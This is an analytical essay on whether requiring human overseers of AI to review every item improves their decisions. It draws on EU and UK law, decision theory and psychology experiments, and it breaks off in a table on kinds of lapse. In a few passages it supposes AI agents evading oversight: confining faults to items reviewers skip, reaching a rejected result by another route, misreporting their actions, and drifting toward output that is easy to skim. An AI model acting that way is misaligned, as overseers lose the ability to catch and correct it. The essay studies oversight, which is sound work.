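# Does requiring overseers to review every consideration improve their judgments?

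## What overseers are required to review, and how improvement is measured

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person, the overseer, watches what an automated system does and can approve, correct or stop it. Some organisations also have an exhaustive-review requirement, which means the overseer must go through every listed item of evidence, or every action the system proposes, before deciding. Supporters expect overseers to judge better when they have looked at more, while critics expect that having to look at everything will tire overseers and lead them to approve by habit.

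Suppose a programmer uses a coding agent, a language-model program that edits files and runs commands on the programmer's computer. The agent displays each command and runs it only after the programmer approves. The first command lists the files in a folder, and the fifth installs a package. The fortieth deletes a directory, which might hold temporary files or the only copy of a customer's records. By then the programmer has approved thirty-nine commands without harm. Whether the fortieth approval protects anyone depends on what the approval rule made the programmer do. Such rules come in at least four versions, which people often confuse.

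The mildest requirement is exposure, which only puts the material in front of the overseer. The command appears on the screen, or the whole case file is attached to an AI recommendation, but nothing shows whether the overseer read it. A stricter version adds a tick or a signature to confirm that the overseer saw the material. This creates a record and gives the organisation someone to blame, but it takes the same effort whether or not the overseer reads anything. Some rules demand an answer that only a reader could give, such as the name of the directory that the command will delete. Others demand reasons for the decision, so that the overseer has to connect the material to a verdict. Even written reasons prove little, since people can use stock phrases, or decide first and find the reasons afterwards.

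### From exposure to a better outcome

A review requirement helps only if overseers pay attention to what they are shown, understand it, change their judgment where it was wrong, and get a better outcome as a result. It can fail at any of these steps. For example, a programmer overseeing an agent may scroll past a delete command, or read it without knowing which folder it points to. They may understand the command but approve it anyway because the agent has been right all morning. Or they may reject it, and the agent may reach the same result by another route.

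Because the links multiply, strengthening one can achieve nothing if doing so weakens another. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 per cent of faulty commands appear on the screen, and that the overseer reads half of what appears, recognises the fault in half of the faulty commands they read, and blocks 90 per cent of the faults they recognise. The overseer then stops 18 per cent of all faults (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9). Now suppose a new rule puts every command on the screen. If the extra material cuts the share that the overseer reads from 50 to 40 per cent, the overseer still stops only 18 per cent of faults.

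A time limit alone can reduce the attention overseers give each item. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people with a background in psychology or computer science two exam exercises with 41 answers each, all graded by an AI system. Participants had 20 minutes to check the grades, or less than 15 seconds an answer. The study did not require them to check every answer, but many tried to and found the approach ineffective and frustrating. Their reports are evidence of how exhaustive review feels under time pressure, but they don't measure how many grading errors it catches.

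The same paper adopts four conditions for an effective overseer from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over one's own conduct (which fatigue undermines), and the intention to do the job properly. Showing overseers every consideration helps only with knowledge, and a long enough review may weaken their control over their own conduct.

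### Hit rate, false alarm rate and base rate

Testing whether a requirement improves judgment means measuring the overseer's accuracy separately on faulty and sound outputs. The hit rate is the share of faulty outputs that the overseer catches. The false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the overseer wrongly rejects. The base rate is the share of all reviewed outputs that are faulty.

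The table follows four imaginary overseers through the same 1,000 commands, of which 20 are faulty, a base rate of 2 per cent.

| Overseer | Faulty commands rejected (of 20) | Sound commands rejected (of 980) | Approval rate | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 16 | 14 | 97.0% | 80% | 1.4% | 98.2% |
| Rejects at random | 1 | 29 | 97.0% | 5% | 3.0% | 95.2% |
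| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 98.0% |
| Anxious | 18 | 182 | 80.0% | 90% | 18.6% | 81.6% |

The careful overseer and the random one have the same approval rate, although the careful one catches sixteen faults and the random one catches one. An approval rate alone therefore does not show how good the oversight is, and this includes the existing figures for coding agents. A very high rate may mean that the overseer is rubber-stamping, or approving without an examination that could have changed the decision, but it may equally mean that the agent makes few mistakes. The share of correct decisions is hardly more informative when faults are rare, because the overseer who approves everything is right 98 per cent of the time.

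The anxious overseer has the best hit rate, but partly because they reject more of everything. They stop two more faults than the careful colleague and block 168 more sound commands. That is worthwhile only if a missed fault does more than 84 times as much harm as a false alarm, before counting the time spent on review. This could easily be true of a deleted customer database, but not of a misspelt comment. A requirement that raises both the hit rate and the false alarm rate may therefore have made people more suspicious without making them better at telling faulty commands from sound ones.

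In ordinary work nobody knows the overseers' hit rate, because nobody has a full list of the errors. An organisation can estimate it by planting errors and counting how many the overseers find.

### What the law demands

The best-known legal rule on human oversight is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems such as those used in hiring, education and law enforcement. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page as of 27 July 2026, the main duty of the provider, the company that supplies the system, is to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence. The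 European Commission's *Article 26* page requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

None of this obliges an overseer to read everything, or even to look at every output. The nearest thing to a compulsory check applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, but the Article does not specify what they must examine. The rule does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum work where EU or national law treats the check as disproportionate.

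Article 14 does not apply yet either. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include the examples above, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Both dates are at least a year later than originally planned. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a law firm's summary, attributes the delay mainly to technical standards that were not ready.

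British guidance comes closer to exhaustive review, though indirectly. UK data protection law places special restrictions and safeguards on significant decisions about people that are "solely automated", meaning that no human was meaningfully involved. An organisation may make such decisions if it meets the conditions, but to stay outside these rules it must show that a human really took part. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links a fine of 825 million euros against Uber to the EU's counterpart of this rule.

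*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a March draft from the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), sets out what counts as a human taking part in a decision. The human should review the decision while the review can still affect the result, be able to influence that result, have authority to change it, understand the system, and take into account "the relevant data and factors" behind the decision. These criteria apply to every decision about a person. Ad hoc spot checks are not enough, because some people's cases would go unchecked.

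The draft thus requires overseers to review every case, but only what is relevant within each. Older guidance is stricter about what they must consider within a case. The ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?* says reviewers must "consider all available input data" and other factors besides. A reviewer who could see only what the system saw might not count as meaningfully involved, however thoroughly they read it. The same guidance warns that if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot demonstrate a genuine assessment, the law may class their decisions as solely automated. Routine agreement is a sensible reason to investigate but a poor basis for concluding that the review was inadequate, since, as the table shows, reviewers of a very accurate system should agree with it nearly always.

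Practice lags behind all this. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently, and as late as 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. For auditing, the ICO's *Human review* recommends manageable caseloads and a log of overrides with the reasons for them. It also suggests "mystery shopping", which means giving reviewers misleading information to test them. If an organisation asks for reasons only when a reviewer overrides the system, the log may make approving the easier choice. The older guidance avoids this problem because it says reviewers should be able to explain acceptances as well as rejections.

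### The case for strict review

Supporters of strict review argue that a person can catch a malfunction or a discriminatory output before it does harm, and that skipping any item risks missing a fault because nobody knows beforehand which item will reveal it. Skipping items carries a further risk with AI agents, because an agent that can predict what the overseer will not inspect could confine its bad behaviour to those items. This second argument supports random checks as much as complete review, but it is a reason to avoid any fixed, predictable list of things to skip.

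Supporters of full review also argue that someone who has read the whole file can answer for the decision. A separate argument concerns legitimacy. A person whom the state refuses a benefit may feel entitled to have a human look at their own case, and reviewing a well-designed sample of other people's cases does not meet that claim. In Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), the legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto observe that EU law assumes human involvement will supply safety, legitimacy and trust, and they warn that it may supply only the appearance of oversight. Finally, supporters argue that people who stop examining the work lose the ability to do so, and that regular full review keeps them in practice.

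The argument from error correction depends on the hit rate, but the claim to a human hearing could still hold if the hit rate were disappointing, though surely not if it were near zero and the public knew.

### Two critiques of oversight rules

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies. Some restrict decisions that involve no human, some require that officials be free to overrule the algorithm, and some require "meaningful" human input, which can include considering all relevant information. Green finds two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. They struggle to tell when an algorithm is wrong, so they defer to bad advice and override good advice. Second, because the policies are built on the assumption that this oversight works, they make faulty algorithms seem legitimate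 and let vendors and agencies shift the blame for harm onto the person who signed off. Strict review would then weaken accountability, even though accountability is an argument for requiring it.

Green's alternative is institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show empirically that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process before the agency could adopt the system. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency. However, evidence that people oversee algorithms badly under existing arrangements does not settle whether exhaustive review fails, because it does not cover every arrangement.

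Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to pursue their own goal while policing the agent, whose plans, tool calls and reasoning arrive faster than anyone can read them. After many approvals, users stop paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue. Over longer periods they lose practice at the underlying task and, with it, the knowledge needed to spot mistakes. The argument builds on the work of the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation that the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moment when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers train agents on user approvals, a feedback loop can form. Tired users approve confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, so agents learn to produce more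 of them, which makes careless approval easier.

They anticipate the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a plan is already running. They also doubt that better explanations will solve the problem, because explanations require more attention from users who are already tired and can increase trust without good reason.

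They propose rationing overseers' attention. Agents could take some actions without approval, software would check whatever needs no judgment, and overseers would review related actions in one batch. At consequential steps, though, they want overseers to put in more effort, perhaps by recording their own view before seeing the agent's or stating what assumption an approval depends on. They also propose planted errors, breaks, rotation and regular work without AI.

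This position paper reports no new experiment. Much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation, programmers' accounts of their own boredom, and studies of people who handed a task to AI. Delegating an essay is different from having to examine one, so the slogan is a plausible hypothesis about approval prompts, not yet a measured effect. A requirement that really made people examine the work might still slow the loss of skill. The dispute is largely about what holds overseers back. Requiring them to see more should help if they lack information, but could make things worse if they lack attention.

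### Why evidence from other fields matters

Few experiments have tested rules that require overseers of AI to review everything. Courts, hospitals and software companies have had similar rules for much longer, and researchers have measured some of the results, including those of surgical checklists across whole populations. Like overseers, the people in these studies have limited time to go through the material a rule requires them to review, and must then make a decision or sign off.

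In other respects, these fields are less like AI oversight. A surgical team checks its own work, and its members can speak to one another. Jurors decide a single case together, with no machine recommending a verdict. A patient who signs a consent form is deciding about their own body, not looking for someone else's mistake. Code review comes closest, but the reviewer has usually dealt with a human colleague whose habits they know and who can explain a strange line. An AI agent may produce forty requests in a morning, all equally fluent, and sometimes misreport what it did. Results from the older fields are therefore better evidence of how people respond to being required to read, tick boxes and explain than of how many of an AI system's faults they would catch.

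## What decision theory predicts about more evidence and limited attention

The ICO's older guidance, under which reviewers must "consider all available input data", resembles what philosophers call the principle of total evidence, the principle that anyone estimating how probable a hypothesis is should use all the evidence they have. Rudolf Carnap, who tried to build a logic of inductive reasoning, stated it in 1947 and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, regarded it as part of the methodology of induction, meaning a rule for using probabilities. *The principle of total evidence reprised*, by Taroni, Aitken and colleagues, traces the idea to John Locke, who wrote in 1689 that a person who judges without learning all they can "cannot acquit himself of judging amiss".

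Without some such principle, true premises can support conflicting forecasts. Suppes (1966), in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, gives the example of a man who is between fifty and sixty and also between fifty-five and sixty-five. People in these two age ranges have different chances of living another fifteen years. The usual solution is to combine both facts and use the figure for people between fifty-five and sixty.

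In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why a probability based on more evidence is better than one based on less. A probability based on one fact about a racehorse is correct relative to that fact, just as one based on twenty facts is correct relative to those twenty. Everyone would rather bet using the twenty facts, but Ayer thought that Carnap's view of probability could not explain why. The statistician I. J. Good replied with a three-page note in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, shows that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931. The result is named after Good, although Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage had also proved versions of it.

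### Good's theorem

According to Good's theorem, an ideal reasoner who can make a free observation before choosing should expect to do at least as well as if they had chosen immediately. This is the reasoner's own expectation before seeing the evidence, which may still turn out to be misleading.

Suppose an overseer must decide whether to approve an AI output that is sound with probability 0.9. Approval is worth 1 if the output is sound and −10 if it is faulty, while rejection is worth 0. Without a review, approval has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, so the overseer should reject the output and get 0. Now suppose a review that takes no time or effort flags 80 per cent of faulty outputs and 10 per cent of sound ones. The table shows the value of each decision after each review result, multiplied by how often that result occurs.

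| Result of the review | How often | Approve | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault found | 0.83 | 0.81 − 0.20 = 0.61 | 0 |
| Fault flagged | 0.17 | 0.09 − 0.80 = −0.71 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | −0.10 | 0 |

Without the review, the overseer has to choose one column for both rows, and the better column totals 0. With the review, the overseer can choose the better entry in each row, approving when the review finds nothing and rejecting when it flags a fault, for a total of 0.61.

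The general proof works in the same way. Write P(e) for the probability of observing e, and U(a | e) for the expected utility of act a once the reasoner has observed e. Then:

- Value of choosing now = the maximum, over all acts a, of Σ P(e) × U(a | e)
- Value of looking first = Σ P(e) × (the maximum, over all acts a, of U(a | e))

Someone who looks at the evidence e before choosing can fit the act to it, while someone who chooses now must use the same act whatever e would have been. The person who looks first can still choose that same act in every case, so they cannot expect to do worse. Schwarz explains in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that the proof compares the maximum of an average with an average of maxima, which is always at least as large.

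The two values are equal when one act is best whatever the evidence shows. This can easily happen in oversight, where faults are often rare. If only 1 per cent of outputs are faulty, approving without a review is worth 0.89. Even a flagged output is then probably sound, and approving it is still slightly better than rejecting it (0.099 − 0.080 = 0.019). The review has no value, because neither result should change the decision. An overseer who felt bound to reject every flagged output would get 0.871, slightly less than the 0.89 from approving everything without a review. With these payoffs, the review starts to have value at a fault rate of about 1.2 per cent.

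Good's theorem supports having overseers read the whole file. Ayer asked about evidence that a person already has, and Good answered that consulting one's own records is itself an observation, worth making "provided that the cost is negligible". Taroni and colleagues apply the argument to a murder trial in Venice. By their account, the court relied on a single item, a match between the victim's DNA and traces on a necklace from the defendant's flat, although an earlier laboratory test had produced no DNA profile and nobody could rule out contamination. The file also contained a fingermark in the victim's blood that matched neither the victim nor the defendant, and shoe marks that matched none of the defendant's shoes. Laboratories had already run all these tests, so the court could have considered the results with almost no extra effort.

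The proof depends on several assumptions:

- Looking is free. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, stress that this excludes costs in time and lost opportunities as well as money.
- Looking does not change the facts that matter. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, recalls a film comedy in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure.
- The reasoner will update by Bayes's rule, then choose the best act, and knows this in advance.
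- The possible observations do not overlap, so that the reasoner learns exactly which one they have made.
- The reasoner cares only about expected utility, and has no further dislike of risk.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) adds a technical condition on the reasoner's starting probabilities. Skyrms also shows that the theorem fails in evidential decision theory, which values an act partly for what it indicates about facts it does not cause. This problem seldom arises in ordinary review.

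The theorem's weakest assumption for an overseer with a long file is that reading takes no time or attention. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026), which proves a general version of the theorem, points out that buyers who could inspect information at no cost would want to keep inspecting. The theorem gives no reason to stop unless inspection uses up something the overseer has in limited supply.

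### Sixty minutes for thirty considerations

Suppose the overseer has 60 minutes to review 30 considerations, exactly one of which contains a fault. Spending t minutes on the faulty one finds the fault with probability 1 − exp(−t/4), which is 39 per cent for two minutes, 63 per cent for four, and 95 per cent for twelve. These figures are invented, but they match the ordinary experience that the first minutes of looking are the most productive.

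An even split gives each item two minutes and finds the fault 39 per cent of the time. Suppose the overseer has good reason to think there is an 80 per cent chance that the fault is in one of five particular items. Spending the whole hour on those five gives each twelve minutes and finds the fault 76 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.95). Concentrating on them finds the fault more often than an even split as long as the chance that they contain it is above about 41 per cent (0.39 / 0.95).

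With these figures, skipping the other 25 items is almost exactly the best plan. After twelve minutes on a suspicious item, a little more time there is worth about as much as a first glance at one of the others. With two hours, the best plan gives about fourteen minutes to each suspicious item and two to each of the rest. It finds the fault 85 per cent of the time, against 63 per cent for an even split. More time therefore justifies looking at everything, but not giving everything equal attention.

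The 76 per cent figure depends on how accurate the overseer's suspicions are. The same problem arises in search theory, the mathematics of looking for things such as lost submarines, and *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) examines it for optimal search plans. If the probability that the fault is in the five items is really 0.3, an overseer who concentrates on them will find it only 29 per cent of the time. An overseer who splits attention evenly will find it 39 per cent of the time wherever it is, which is an advantage when nobody has tested the method of choosing items.

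That advantage is largest against an adversary. Someone who knows which 25 items the overseer skips will put the fault in one of them, so selective review will miss it, while the even split will still find it 39 per cent of the time. No plan can guarantee a higher rate under these assumptions. If the overseer picks five items at random, the adversary can't know which ones will be skipped, but the overseer finds the fault only 16 per cent of the time.

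The even split does badly, however, if the overseer needs time to understand each item before starting to search it. Suppose this takes 1.5 minutes per item, perhaps to work out which customer a record belongs to. An even split then leaves thirty seconds to search each item, and the chance of finding the fault falls to about 12 per cent. Reviewing only five items picked at random now gives a better chance, 15 per cent, and reviewing thirteen picked at random gives 23 per cent.

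| How the overseer spends the hour | No orientation cost | Adversary knows the plan | 1.5 minutes of orientation per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 items equally | 39% | 39% | 12% |
| Five suspicious items (0.8 likely to hold the fault) | 76% | 0% | 74% |
| Five items at random | 16% | 16% | 15% |
| Thirteen items at random | 30% | 30% | 23% |

In the adversary column, the overseer needs no time to get oriented, and the adversary knows how many items the overseer draws at random but not which ones. The time needed to get oriented may explain some of the frustration in the grading study by Faas and colleagues, since reading each question could have used up most of the few seconds available for checking its answer.

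An overseer can also look at everything briefly and then examine a few items closely. *Epistemic Throughput* (2026) analyses this mathematically as quick inspection of many records followed by thorough verification of a few. Verifying records at random gives a baseline gain proportional to the number verified. Inspecting more records can raise the gain above that baseline, but only to the extent that it helps identify which records deserve verification. Lawyers use similar reasoning when they have software filter documents before people read them.

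The gains from directing attention may be much smaller in practice than in a model. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) tested a method that learns where human checks of AI predictions are most useful and sends more of them there. In synthetic experiments, the method matched the accuracy of an even allocation with up to 22.7 per cent fewer human labels. On real survey data, with 68 tasks and over 2,000 respondents, the reduction was at most 4.5 per cent. The study measured errors in statistical estimates, not missed faults, but its results are a reason not to assume that somebody always knows which five items to suspect.

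### Attention as a cost

The economist Herbert Simon wrote in 1971 that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention," in an essay quoted at length in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015). Simon suggested that newspaper readers count their reading time as part of what the paper costs them. The same reasoning applies to organisations, where a new information system reduces the demand on people's attention only if it takes in more information than it puts out. By this test, an AI system that adds a page of explanation to each request helps the overseer only if the page saves more reading than it requires.

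Suppes had raised a related difficulty for Carnap. Probability theory describes how to revise a belief after noticing something, but not what to notice. A driver who admires the landscape for forty seconds while driving fast is irrational, however well they reason about what they see. Suppes thought an adequate theory of rationality would have to explain which information a person should attend to, and doubted that anyone could derive this from conditional probability.

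Economists have since built theories that put a price on attention. The best known is rational inattention, which the economist Christopher Sims, in *Rational inattention and monetary economics*, bases on the idea that people can process only a finite amount of information. In a common version, a person chooses what to learn so as to maximise

expected payoff − λ × I

where I is the average amount by which looking reduces their uncertainty, in the units of information theory, and λ is the price of attention. Sims developed the idea to explain why people react slowly to economic news that they could easily look up. As Engh (2026) recounts, Matějka and McKay (2015) and Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019) later made the theory workable for choices among a limited number of actions, which would include approving or rejecting an output.

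A rationally inattentive person ignores some things completely and makes mistakes about others. *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets* links both effects to limited attention. People consider only some of their options, and they may choose differently in situations that look identical. An overseer who uses their attention as well as possible will still miss some faults, so a missed fault does not prove negligence. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) reaches a similar conclusion about when to stop gathering evidence. If each new piece takes time or effort to read, at some point the next one is not worth reading.

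In the approval example, the review raises the expected value by 0.61 when 10 per cent of outputs are faulty, by about 0.06 when 2 per cent are, and by nothing when 1 per cent are. It is therefore rational for an overseer who counts the effort of each review as a loss of 0.1 to review outputs when 10 per cent are faulty and to rubber-stamp them when 2 per cent are. The organisation may well want a review in both cases, because the overseer makes the effort while somebody else bears most of the harm. Requiring a signature on every item does not remove the overseer's reason to save effort.

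Interviews in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) partly fit this account. People who worked with AI agents said they checked more or less closely depending on the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. But some described lapses they had not noticed at the time, which are hard to call choices. Self-reports cannot establish how much of the reduced checking was deliberate. In a simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), safety was highest when people reviewed only some of an agent's actions, but this result followed from an assumption that reviewers tire as requests accumulate.

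### When it can be rational not to look

Everything so far assumes that overseers respond sensibly to what they read. If they don't, even free evidence can do harm. Ahmed and Salow cite work by the economist John Geanakoplos, who showed that Good's theorem can fail for people who take signals at face value, forget things or engage in wishful thinking.

Suppose the earlier overseer, whose review is worth 0.61, also receives an explanation from the AI system that is equally persuasive whether the output is sound or faulty. An ideal reasoner would learn nothing from the explanation and lose nothing by reading it. But if it persuades this overseer to approve half of the outputs that the review flagged, the expected value drops to about 0.26. An overseer who knows they are this easily persuaded should not read the explanation.

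Recording one's own answer before seeing the AI's is useful only to people whose judgment shifts too far towards whatever they see first. An ideal reasoner would reach the same conclusion in either order.

Ahmed and Salow argue that free evidence can be harmful even to someone who processes it faithfully. They imagine an unmarked clock with one hand and sixty possible positions, which a person can read only to within one position either way. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of those are even, so the glance makes "even" look more likely when the truth is odd. At every position, the glance favours the wrong answer in this way. Anyone betting on odd or even would therefore do better not to look, even though they know all this beforehand. The example relies on a disputed view of perception, on which people cannot always tell exactly what their evidence is, and Ahmed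 and Salow claim only that the view is not obviously wrong. The example does show that an imprecise look can be worse than none, but reading this clock is very different from skimming a list of commands as a programmer might.

Their other counterexample concerns people who dislike risk more than standard theory allows. Inconclusive evidence can move a person closer to the truth or further from it. Expected utility theory implies that the possible gains always make up for the risk of being misled, but a sufficiently cautious person might disagree.

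Ahmed and Salow propose the safer principle of making the act depend on the true answer to a question whenever this is free, which doesn't require anyone to learn the answer. For example, a program that blocks every deletion outside a temporary folder makes the outcome depend on where the file is, even if no overseer reads the path. This supports the proposal by Mitchell and colleagues to let software handle checks that need no judgment, as long as somebody can state in advance what the program should look for.

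### Predictions

If overseers are limited by attention, they should catch a smaller share of planted faults when the list of items grows but the time to review it doesn't. The drop should be largest where each item takes a long time to understand, and should mostly disappear if the time grows with the list. If overseers mainly lack information, a longer list of relevant items should help them even with no extra time.

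Selective review should beat full review only when the selection method does much better than chance. To test this fairly, researchers have to plant faults among both the skipped and the selected items. The advantage should shrink once whoever causes the faults learns which items reviewers skip, unless the selection is random.

Rational inattention and fatigue both predict that scrutiny will decline over a long run of sound outputs. Rational inattention predicts that scrutiny will recover, even late in a session, if missing a fault has worse consequences or overseers learn that faults have become more common. If overseers are worn out, a break should help more than an incentive.

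Giving overseers unlimited time would test whether they handle evidence as Good's theorem assumes. Irrelevant evidence, by definition, leaves the probability of a hypothesis unchanged, so adding it should not change an ideal reasoner's judgment. If irrelevant facts weaken people's response to relevant ones, an effect psychologists call dilution, requiring overseers to read everything could make their judgments less accurate even without time pressure.

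## Laboratory experiments on judgment with more information

In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp tested whether people understand someone better after reading more about them. He gave 32 judges a real man's case history in four instalments. Eight were practising clinical psychologists and the rest psychology students. After each instalment, the judges answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about the man's attitudes and behaviour, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. With five options per question, guessing would have scored 20 per cent. After the first instalment, a single paragraph, the judges got 26 per cent right and expected to get 33 per cent. After the last instalment, they got 28 per cent right and expected to get 53 per cent.

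Reading the whole file made the judges much more confident but hardly more accurate. However, Oskamp used only one case, and its file may have contained little that helped answer his questions. An ideal reader would have noticed this and stayed unsure. The judges seem to have treated the amount they had read as a sign of how much they knew. An overseer who has just worked through a long file could make the same mistake.

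### The dilution effect

Irrelevant information can also change people's judgments. In 1981 Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Ronald Lemley reported that people who knew only how many hours a week a student studied guessed the student's grades confidently. When people also learned something irrelevant, such as how many plants the student kept, the study hours influenced them less and their guesses moved towards the average.

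Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, tested whether people would avoid this mistake if they had to justify their judgments. They randomly assigned 160 undergraduates to different versions of the task. Before seeing any evidence, half were told that researchers would interview them on tape about how they formed their impressions. The others were told that nobody could trace their answers. All read that a student called Robert studied either 3 or 31 hours a week, and some read further facts. They then predicted Robert's grade average, knowing that the university's average was about 3.0. The table gives the mean distance between their predictions and 3.0.

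| What participants read | Not accountable | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Study hours only | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Study hours and irrelevant facts | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Study hours and further reasons for the same conclusion | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Study hours and reasons for the opposite conclusion | 0.18 | 0.08 |

The irrelevant facts shrank the distance by 45 per cent among people who expected no interview and by 82 per cent among those who expected one. Accountability made people respond more to both relevant and irrelevant facts. The accountable participants' notes show how they came to use the irrelevant ones. One decided that Robert's cheerfulness was a sign of superficiality, and another that occasional tennis showed a high energy level. A second scenario, about whether a therapy patient was likely to be a child abuser, produced the same pattern of dilution.

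Psychologists disagree about whether dilution is a mistake. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes part of it to the ordinary conversational rule that people mention things because they matter. On this account, participants reasonably assumed that a researcher who told them about tennis had a reason to. An exhaustive-review requirement could encourage the same assumption, since it implies that every item on the list deserves attention. Peters and Rothbart argue in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect* that irrelevant details weaken a prediction when they make the person seem a less typical example of, say, a hard-working student, and that details that fit the stereotype can strengthen it. *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* uses simple visual stimuli, for which each judgment has a correct answer, to dispute the view that people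 combine evidence badly.

Robert was fictional, so nobody could check which predictions about his grades were most accurate. In *The Role of Complex Thought in Clinical Prediction*, Ruscio (2000) asked 112 undergraduates to predict how antisocial each of 100 real male patients was, on a scale from 0 to 19, and could analyse the answers of 106. Everyone saw two test scores that were fairly good predictors. Some participants saw nothing else, some also saw two more good predictors, and others also saw three or six poor ones. Ruscio told them which predictors were poor, which should have made them less likely to assume that everything on the page was relevant.

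The average correlation between people's predictions and the truth was 0.42 among those who saw only good predictors and 0.34 among those who also saw poor ones. This gap may exaggerate the harm from the poor predictors, because half of those who saw only good predictors had two extra good ones. But the participants' strategies also suggest that poor predictors reduced accuracy. Of the 53 people who saw poor predictors, 34 predicted roughly as if they were ignoring them, while the other 19 gave every score equal weight and were less accurate. People who enjoy hard thinking did better than others with three poor predictors and worse with six.

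Ruscio also found that some dilution helps. Accuracy was highest among people whose predictions were moderately spread out, probably because people tend to make predictions that are too extreme to begin with. As in Oskamp's study, participants were far too confident. For each man, they gave a range that they were 75 per cent sure contained his true score, but the typical participant's ranges contained it only 38 per cent of the time. Confidence was most realistic when participants had four good predictors and least realistic when they had two good and six poor ones.

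These results are evidence against Good's theorem as a description of how people judge. A shortage of time cannot easily explain them, because participants had at most eight numbers to consider for each man and could take breaks. To improve overseers' judgments, a rule that made them read everything would therefore also have to help them decide what to ignore.

### Demands to think that helped

Some instructions do improve judgment, particularly when they tell people what to think about. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) ran two experiments on people's tendency to favour what they already believe. In one, students with strong views on capital punishment read research for and against its deterrent effect. People with strong views usually find fault with the research they dislike and become surer of their original view. Some students were told to be as fair and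 unbiased as possible, while others were told to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study's methods the same way if its results had supported the other side. The second instruction reduced the bias more. It also worked better in the other experiment, in which people tested a hunch about someone's personality.

Both groups had the same material, so the improvement came from a particular question rather than from more evidence. In 2000, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found something similar when they studied anchoring, the pull that a suggested number has on a person's own estimate, among experts in a realistic setting. Experts who listed arguments against the suggested number were less influenced by it. An overseer could do the equivalent by asking what would make an output wrong before approving it.

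Accountability has had mixed effects on judgment. Tetlock and Boettger cite earlier experiments in which it improved people's memory for evidence in a legal case, stopped them from giving too much weight to what they read first, and made their confidence more realistic. In Ruscio's experiment, participants who expected to justify their strategy to their peers were no more accurate than the others, and their confidence was more realistic only if they had seen no poor predictors.

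Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed this research and concluded that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thought only under narrow conditions. People need to know that they will have to explain themselves before they form an opinion, because those who have already made up their minds tend to defend their decision. They also should not know which answer their audience prefers, because then they can simply give it. The audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and about how people reached their decisions.

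An approval rule can easily break these conditions. A programmer whose manager wants the project finished knows which answer the manager wants, and one who writes a justification after clicking "approve" has already committed to the decision. Asking how someone decided (process accountability) may still be better than judging them only by the outcome, although *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* warns of blind spots in the research that favours it. The dilution experiments suggest that if the audience rewards overseers for mentioning every item, they may give weight to items that deserve none.

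Most of these participants were students making judgments that had no consequences. Because the researchers assigned the instructions at random, they could be fairly sure that the instructions caused the differences, which is rarely possible with records of daily work. But they could not measure how often a professional misses a real fault, or what happens after months of routine approvals. The experiments also nearly guaranteed that people read the material. Tetlock and Boettger gave participants five minutes to think about each short description. The experiments therefore tested how people use information they have read, and an overseer facing a forty-item list may not read every item.

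### Four kinds of lapse

The fatigue that critics of exhaustive review warn about could be any of several problems, which have different causes and call for different remedies.

| Lapse | What brings it on | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Watching for a long time for brief, unpredictable signals | Shorter watches |
| Habituation | Seeing the same prompt again and again | Fewer or more varied prompts |
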